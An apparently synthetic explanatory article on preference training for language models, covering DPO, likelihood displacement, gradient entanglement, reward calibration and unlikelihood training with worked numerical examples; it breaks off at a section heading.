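# Learning what to avoid separately from learning what to pursue in preference training

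## Preference pairs and three ways to separate approval from rejection

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers train the model on judgements that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is bad. Most methods take two answers to the same prompt and train on the difference between them, which combines approval of one and rejection of the other into a single signal. A smaller group of methods handles bad outputs separately.

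### How a language model assigns probability to a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

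If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its $m$ tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

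$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are very small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood, which is −4.6 in this example. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

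Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use this quantity. Developers collect prompts with good answers and minimise the negative log-likelihood of those answers, which raises the probability of each token in them. The data contains no examples marked as bad. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning moves the model token by token towards one particular text, while preference training works on whole responses and includes examples to avoid.

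Adding bad examples to training does not always help much. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared imitation of good examples with training on both good and bad ones, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. The bad examples helped a great deal when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but little when an output was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The comparison measured how well the models ranked outputs, not how well they wrote them.

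### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected response tells the student to say they were busy, and adds, "Professors have to deal with it."

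To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of choosing one response over another depend on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

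Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. If one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, raters pick it about 73% of the time. A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model that outputs a single number. It learns $r$ from many pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. In the recipe that Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, developers fine-tune a model on good answers, train a reward model on preference pairs, and then have the language model generate answers and adjust it towards those with high reward. The last step maximises

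$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of drift: the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the model in training. If the reference gives two possible answers 50% each and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Without a price, the model can wander off to outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

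### The DPO loss on one pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective is the reference model reweighted by reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

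Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing more than this difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from log-likelihoods:

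$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-likelihood of response $y$ since training began. The loss falls as $\Delta$ for the chosen response rises relative to $\Delta$ for the rejected one. The table shows two possible training outcomes for one invented pair, with $\beta=0.1$.

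| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood of chosen response | −40 | −36 | −44 |
| Log-likelihood of rejected response | −38 | −46 | −54 |
| Change in chosen | 0 | +4 | −4 |
| Change in rejected | 0 | −8 | −16 |
| Difference between the changes | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The chosen response became about 55 times more likely in outcome A and about 55 times less likely in outcome B. Researchers call the kind of drop seen in B likelihood displacement. The DPO loss is the same in both outcomes because the rejected response fell far enough in B to keep the difference at 12.

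The same is true of the gradient, which determines each update to the model. DPO raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it multiplies both terms by the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the loss. This weight shrinks as the gap widens, from 0.05 before training to 0.023 in either outcome. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

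DPO became popular because it is simple and works. In the 2023 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. DPO is the standard example of a joint pairwise objective, a loss that depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

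### What a pair leaves out

Suppose someone asks for a message that will frighten a former colleague into silence, and the rater picks the milder of two threats. Someone else asks why the sky is blue, and the rater picks the shorter of two correct explanations. On a scale where zero marks the border of the acceptable, the threats might score −8 and −9 and the explanations 9 and 8. The Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice is 73% for both pairs. Training on these pairs raises the probability of a threat and lowers the probability of a good explanation.

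More preference pairs will not establish a zero point for the reward, which has to come from outside the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given question changes none of the comparisons between those answers. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once someone fixes the reward of one reference response.

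Such pairs are common in real data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the responses in two widely used safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected ones were safe, so both responses were unsafe in at least 80% of pairs. In the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that they checked, 6.6% of the chosen responses were unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected ones were safe, so both were safe in at least 80% of pairs. These figures depend on one judge model's threshold for calling a response unsafe, and some of the labels are wrong. But much of the pattern is expected when raters compare two responses, because a rater who must pick the safer of two unsafe answers still picks an unsafe one.

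How much this matters for the finished model is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes a small test of DPO on 2,000 pairs of high-quality responses and 2,000 pairs of low-quality ones. The two responses in each pair had tied scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following, a Llama model won 2.7% of comparisons after training on the high-quality pairs and 2.9% after training on the low-quality ones. A Mistral model won 4.2% and 3.3%. Quality had no consistent effect, but with tied scores there was little to learn from either set. In contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen responses drives DPO's results and the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. Both findings can be true. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, but its gradient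 still pushes up the probability of the chosen one, so it helps if that response is good.

The missing information is not hard to collect. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the paper that introduced the dataset, describe safety labels for 265,000 single answers, separate from the comparisons. They used such labels to train a cost model, a network that scores harm, with one classification term per response:

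$$-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. When two answers are both harmful, training now pushes the cost of both above zero, whichever is worse. The resulting zero point fell where human graders put the border between safe and unsafe. DPO can use such a label only to filter pairs. Kumar and colleagues filtered with their judge's labels, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

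### Three kinds of separation

One remedy is to give rejected outputs their own term in the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write such separate-term objectives as

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_c\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right)+\ell_r\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

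with two functions that a designer can shape independently. One version of DIL, a method with roots in imitation learning, uses $\ell_c(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ and $\ell_r(u)=-\log\sigma(-u)$. On the pair in the table this loss is 1.39 before training, 0.02 in outcome A and 4.02 in outcome B. DPO cannot tell A from B, while DIL rates B as worse than no training at all. Some separate-term methods, such as KTO, do not need pairs either. They can learn from single outputs with a label of good or bad, that is, from accepted and rejected samples.

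Preference training can also use rejected samples alone. *Negating Negatives* (2024), for example, aligns a model with negative samples labelled by humans. A model could avoid every rejected sample by outputting gibberish, so these methods need an anchor that keeps the model usable while training makes the bad outputs less likely. The anchor can be a KL penalty against the reference model, ordinary training text, or samples that the model generated itself.

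The remaining approach leaves the main model unchanged and builds a second model, an anti-expert, that produces undesirable output. During generation, the system subtracts a fraction of each of the anti-expert's logits from the main model's logit for the same token. Suppose the main model has a logit of 2 for an insult and 1 for a neutral word, and the anti-expert has 3 and 0. Subtracting half of the anti-expert's logits leaves 0.5 and 1, so the neutral word becomes more likely than the insult.

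All three approaches, like DPO, can make a rejected answer unlikely on a prompt from the training data. The central question is how the model behaves on prompts that nobody labelled. A model trained separately on what to avoid might avoid a wider class of bad outputs, or better resist attempts to elicit them. Or it might behave about the same as a model trained with DPO on the same data.

A decent argument supports that last possibility. Chen and colleagues show that any loss built from the two log-likelihoods, joint or separate, updates the model along the same two directions, one that raises the chosen response and one that lowers the rejected response. The choice of loss only sets the weight on each direction. Over thousands of steps, different weights can still lead to very different models, as outcomes A and B suggest, but a separate term gives the model no new information about a given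 pair. Differences in data also complicate comparisons in practice. Methods that accept unpaired or purely negative samples often train on data that DPO cannot use, so if they do better, the data may be the reason.

An early experiment favours separation in a limited setting. Askell and colleagues pre-trained some preference models on ranked pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and others on a version that split each pair into two independent judgements, one that the better text is good and one that the worse text is bad. After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, the models that started from separate judgements were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. With 5,000 pairs, the lead was about 2 points. They argue that a detailed ranking learned on one kind of text has to be unlearned on another, while a rough sense of good and bad carries over more easily,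 and they supported this with an experiment on synthetic data. However, these models only score text, and a model that writes text may behave differently.

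## Why a pairwise loss can lower the chosen response along with the rejected one

DPO often makes both responses less likely, with the rejected one falling faster (outcome B in the previous section's table). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, saw this when they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so a change that lowers one can lower the other, even though half of the DPO gradient works to raise the chosen response.

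### Two directions and two weights

Write $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the log-likelihoods of the chosen and the rejected response (the letters stand for winner and loser). Each has a gradient, $s_w=\nabla_\theta z_w$ and $s_l=\nabla_\theta z_l$. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that log-likelihood fastest. If a loss depends on the model only through $z_w$ and $z_l$, the chain rule says that gradient descent moves the parameters along

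$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l,\qquad d_w=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w},\quad d_l=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}$$

Chen and colleagues call this the incentive-score decomposition. The loss supplies only the two weights. In the table, $k$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens, and $\Delta$ is again the change in a response's log-likelihood.

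| Objective | Weight on chosen, $d_w$ | Weight on rejected, $d_l$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | $k$ | $k$ |
| CPO (adds a bonus for the chosen log-likelihood) | $k+\lambda$ | $k$ |
| SimPO (divides log-likelihoods by response length) | $k$ / length of chosen | $k$ / length of rejected |
| DIL, the version described earlier | $\sigma(-\Delta_w)$ | $\sigma(\Delta_l)$ |

To see what a small step does to the chosen response, take the inner product of $s_w$ with the step, and do the same with $s_l$ for the rejected response. The rates of change are

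$$\dot z_w=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

$$\dot z_l=d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-d_l\|s_l\|^2$$

The term $d_w\|s_w\|^2$ raises the probability of the chosen response, as intended. The term $d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ comes from lowering the rejected response, and it counteracts that increase whenever the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence "gradient entanglement".

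Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is then $0.8\times1\times2=1.6$. With $d_w$ fixed at 1, three values of $d_l$ give three different results:

| $d_l/d_w$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (as in DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
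| 0.3 | +0.52 | +0.4 | +0.12 |

The margin grows in every row. It can grow because both responses fall and the rejected one falls faster, because the chosen response holds or rises while the rejected one falls, or because both rise and the chosen one rises faster. The optimisation in the DPO row is working as intended, since the DPO loss decreases as the margin widens. The gradient of the margin is $s_w-s_l$, so equal weights widen it fastest for a given step size.

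The bottom row matters as much as the top one if the aim is to stop a model from producing something. Yuan and colleagues point out that a harmful rejected response can become more likely while the loss goes down. A bonus for the chosen response, as in CPO, makes this outcome more probable because it increases $d_w$ without changing $d_l$.

### The band of ratios that preserves the chosen response

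In the example, the chosen response does not fall as long as $1-1.6\,d_l/d_w\ge0$, which means a ratio of at most 0.625. The rejected response does not rise as long as $1.6-4\,d_l/d_w\le0$, which means a ratio of at least 0.4. In general, with $\rho$ for the cosine and $\rho>0$, both conditions hold when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_w\|}{\|s_l\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_l}{d_w}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_w\|}{\|s_l\|}$$

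Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band, though they state it for the inverse ratio, $d_w/d_l$, which here runs from 1.6 to 2.5. The upper end is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower end, which is 1.56 times at a cosine of 0.8 but only 1.11 times at 0.95. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights work.

DPO's ratio is always 1. When the cosine is 0.8, that ratio lies inside the band only if neither gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the other. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often longer, which lowers the whole band and can put DPO's ratio above it.

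DIL's two weights also start at 0.5 each, but if the chosen response falls by 1 and the rejected one by 3, the weights become 0.73 and 0.05, a ratio of about 0.065. In the example, that ratio is below the band, so both responses would now rise, and the chosen one would recover. DPO has no such correction because its two weights shrink together. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DIL mostly stayed inside the band.

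However, separate terms do not guarantee this. DDRO, a separate-term loss based on density ratios, fell visibly outside the band on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The balance between the weights matters more than whether the loss has one term or two.

### Why the two gradients overlap

The simplest case is a pair of responses that share many words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the responses were "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the chosen response. When both responses ended in "sentiment", that probability fell, and it fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

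The probability of the word that differed changed as intended, but the shared words after it became less likely. DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", and the model treats these contexts so similarly that each update affects both. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the decrease outweighs the increase because they assume that the model gives the shared words lower probability in the rejected response, and the gradient on a token is larger when its probability is lower. A longer shared ending therefore causes a larger drop in the chosen response's probability.

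Shared words are one cause, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found it even with single-token responses. Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the likelihood of a single-token chosen response when only the model's last layer is trained and the rest is held fixed. Razin and colleagues prove essentially the same thing under that restriction, and show that displacement becomes possible once the model's internal state can change too.

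### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses fall, something else must rise. There are two main accounts of what that is.

Razin and colleagues look at the geometry of the last layer. The model represents the text so far as a vector, $h$, and stores another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and that token's vector. For single-token responses, DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so any component those two vectors share cancels out.

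In an invented example, each token's vector has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for plainness. The chosen token is "No", with vector $(2,1)$, and the rejected token is "Never", with vector $(3,0)$. A step equal to the difference, $(2,1)-(3,0)=(-1,1)$, moves $h$ from $(1,3)$ to $(0,4)$.

| Token | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
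| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 5 | 87% | 4 | 49.5% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | 3 | 12% | 0 | 1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 1 | 2% | 4 | 49.5% |

"Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving away from it reduces negation in general, and "Yes" benefits.

Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They asked models whether they would say a given statement, and ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell at one stage from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight stable runs.

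But the reversal did not last. By step 25, the tokens gaining the most probability in OLMo-1B were variants of "no" with a leading space, which mean the same as the chosen token. In Gemma-2B, the probability of the chosen "No" had risen by 0.84 by step 100. In some runs, a Llama-3-8B model trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" briefly shifted probability to words such as "Perhaps" and "Never" before shifting it to "Sure". These runs show that probability can move to an opposite answer and that more training on the same prompt can bring it back.

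Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account, which they call the squeezing effect. Because of the softmax, a gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers one token's log-probability raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\,\pi(i)$, so the most likely of those tokens gets the largest increase.

If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, penalising the last with a step of 2 changes them to about 79%, 16%, 5% and 0.3%. The most likely token gains about 19 points, but fewer than 5 of those come from the penalised token. The rest come from the two other tokens, which were not penalised. The downward push on the rejected token's logit is $\eta(1-\pi)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi$ is the token's probability, so the push is nearly at full strength when the token is already improbable. Penalising a token the model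 would hardly ever produce therefore mainly concentrates probability on what the model already favours.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and several other kinds of text, and all of them became less likely. The sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response became more likely, with its log-likelihood rising from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. Those tokens may not form a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift of probability toward the most likely tokens explains why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training. Eight epochs is a long run, though, compared with the single epoch Chen and colleagues used.

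Their counterintuitive remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before running DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so penalising them has a weaker squeezing effect. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned only on the chosen responses, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude 3 as the judge, the result was in the same direction, but the figure was 60%.

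*SPS* (2026) derives the same effect for whole sequences in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds the effect when the model already avoids the rejected response. It attributes this to an unregulated gradient on the rejected side rather than to preference training as such. If this is right, it matters which rejected responses are used and whether their weight can be reduced separately.

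### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In one worrying example of displacement, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers had each model generate two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its preference pairs for one epoch with DPO.

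Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A competing goal of helpfulness could not explain this, since every label favoured refusing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, and this made refusals in general less likely. Training only on pairs of refusals also reduced refusals, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

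The similarity of the two answers explains this result better than squeezing does. The rejected answers were on-policy, so they were not improbable, and the model's most likely response to most of these prompts was presumably already a refusal. If squeezing had moved probability to that response, refusals should have increased. The result also means that sampling from the model itself, which Ren and Sutherland recommend, is not enough to prevent displacement.

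To find the risky pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of each response. Calling the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$, they define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

With equal weights, the chosen response becomes less likely when $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$ is positive. CHES has the same form but uses internal states instead of gradients, so it takes little compute. CHES ranked subsets of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, in exactly the same order as displacement did. In the subsets with low CHES scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The edit distance between the two responses, an earlier proposal, did not predict displacement.

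Razin and colleagues then repeated the refusal training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusals went up instead of down. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The comparison with the full run is imperfect because the filtered run probably made only one update, while the full run made about a dozen. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32. When they kept more than 15% of the pairs, refusal rates dropped again.

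A simpler fix also worked. Training on pairs of one human-labelled refusal and one human-labelled non-refusal caused no displacement, although that run used a lower learning rate. The models are small and date from 2024, but the mechanism does not depend on their size. A developer who wants to make an already cautious model safer will naturally collect many pairs in which both responses are refusals.

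### Reward calibration and its results

The middle of the disentanglement band, on a logarithmic scale, is $d_l/d_w=\|s_w\|/\|s_l\|$, or 0.5 in the worked example. Yuan and colleagues suggested reweighting the two terms to hit this value. Chen and colleagues developed the idea into reward calibration, which works with any of the losses in the first table. At each step it estimates the lengths of both gradients from the last trainable layer, smooths the estimates over time, multiplies $d_w$ by a factor $\alpha$ and divides $d_l$ by it:

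$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|}{d_w/d_l}}$$

The example has $\alpha=\sqrt2$, which changes DPO's weights from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen response then rises at a rate of 0.28, and the rejected one falls at a rate of 0.57. The extra computation added about 3% to training time on Mistral-7B and 18% on the much smaller Pythia-410M.

Calibration usually changed the likelihoods as intended, but its effect on the finished models was less consistent. The scores below are averages over standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

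| Model | Objective | Without calibration | With calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B | SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| Pythia-2.8B | CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B | DIL | 36.39 | 36.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL | 43.72 | 45.05 |

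The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is by far the largest in the table, but it is probably misleading. A row labelled "Baseline", presumably the model before preference training, already scores 36.13, so calibration mostly undid damage. After two epochs instead of one, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The damaged model also scored near chance on two multiple-choice tests but kept a normal score on grade-school mathematics. This looks more like a fault in one run or its evaluation than a typical effect of DPO.

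Most of the other differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are often between 1 and 3 points on a single test. The Pythia results also raise a doubt about the band itself. The two best scores without calibration came from DDRO, which ran outside the band, and CPO, which tended to drift to or past the band's lower edge, the side on which both responses become more likely. Calibration moved DDRO towards the centre of the band, and its score fell by 1.35 points.

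The results on open-ended answers were better. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.6% of comparisons against its baseline, while calibrated DIL, which had less to correct, won 51.4%. None of these tests measured whether the models were better at avoiding harmful output, where displacement caused the most damage in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

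Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Much of it is probably benign. When a Llama-3-8B model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but by the end nearly all of the probability had moved to lowercase "yes". They also note that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which would be hard to explain if displacement usually did serious harm.

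Some decline is to be expected for a purely statistical reason. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that it is inevitable. Suppose the developers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model produces each of them about as often as it occurs in the data. The average change in their log-likelihood is then

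$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le0$$

Suppose two answers each make up half of the chosen responses, and the reference model also gives each a 50% probability. If training moves the model to 90% and 10%, the average log-probability of the chosen responses changes by $0.5\log1.8+0.5\log0.2\approx-0.51$. It falls even if the 90% answer is the better one, because any movement away from the reference lowers this average. The fall is not inevitable, because the reference rarely matches the distribution of chosen responses exactly. Chosen responses did rise in Razin and colleagues' low-CHES subsets.

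A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can also be desirable. In a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF, where most of the chosen responses are unsafe, a developer should want many of them to become less likely. Yuan and colleagues make a related point about pairs sampled from a model still in training, for which it is unclear whether the chosen response should become more likely at all. But when the chosen responses are ones the model ought to give, such as correct proofs, working code or refusals of dangerous requests, a fall is a reason to sample from the model and read what it now produces, because the likelihoods of the two labelled responses do not show what replaced them.

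## Unlikelihood training and the shape of a penalty

Four years before DPO, researchers gave language models a separate penalty for bad output, to reduce repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue other passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. About 43% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One passage about song lyrics turned into a list of languages and then the word "Portuguese" repeated over and over.

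Their remedy, unlikelihood training, keeps ordinary likelihood training and adds a penalty for a list $\mathcal{C}$ of negative tokens, which the model should not produce at that position:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, each probability is conditional on the preceding text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 2.3 for a negative token with probability 0.9 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.01. Because the penalty is its own term in the loss, unlikelihood training is a separate-term objective.

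### Choosing the negative tokens

In the token-level form, every word that has already appeared in the text is a negative token, unless it is the correct next word. If the text is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the negatives are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". This needs no human labels and discourages very common words. But the preceding text always comes from a human writer, so the model never trains on the repetitive text it generates itself.

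The sequence-level form fixes this with on-policy samples. The model is given 50 words of real text and generates 100 more, and the loss penalises each generated word in a repeated sequence. About half of the updates use this penalty, and the rest use the original training loss on real text as the anchor. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates in total.

Penalising a random 10% of the generated words cut repetition under greedy decoding from 43% to 25%, perhaps because many of those words were repeats anyway. Penalising a random 90% left it at 43%, while penalising actual repeats cut it to 13%.

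### How hard each penalty pushes

Suppose a negative token has logit $z$ and probability $p$. Under the softmax, $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p$$

An obvious alternative is gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, which means running likelihood training backwards and minimising $\log p$. It lowers the logit with strength $1-p$, the push behind the squeezing effect. The two methods therefore act most strongly at opposite ends of the scale:

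| Probability of the negative token | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood penalty fades as a token becomes less likely because its loss cannot fall below zero. Reducing a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by about 0.01 and leaves almost nothing to gain. The same reduction lowers $\log p$, which gradient ascent minimizes, by 4.6, and the next hundredfold reduction lowers it by another 4.6. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point, which is why it can end in collapse.

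The push on the other tokens differs by the same factor. Gradient ascent raises the logit of another token $j$ by an amount proportional to $p_j$, and unlikelihood raises it by $p_j\cdot p/(1-p)$. For a single token at a single position, the two penalties push the logits in the same direction, and an unlikelihood step is $p/(1-p)$ times as long, so the shape of the penalty determines how hard training pushes and when it stops, but not where the probability goes.

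This makes the squeezing effect much smaller. In the earlier four-token example, gradient ascent on the least likely token raised the most likely one from 60% to about 79%. An unlikelihood step with the same step size raises it only to 61%.

DPO's update on a rejected token has the same form as gradient ascent, scaled by a weight that the chosen and rejected responses share. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, the DPO loss is lowest when the probability of the rejected response is close to zero, regardless of the probability of the chosen response.

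### Where unlikelihood sends the probability

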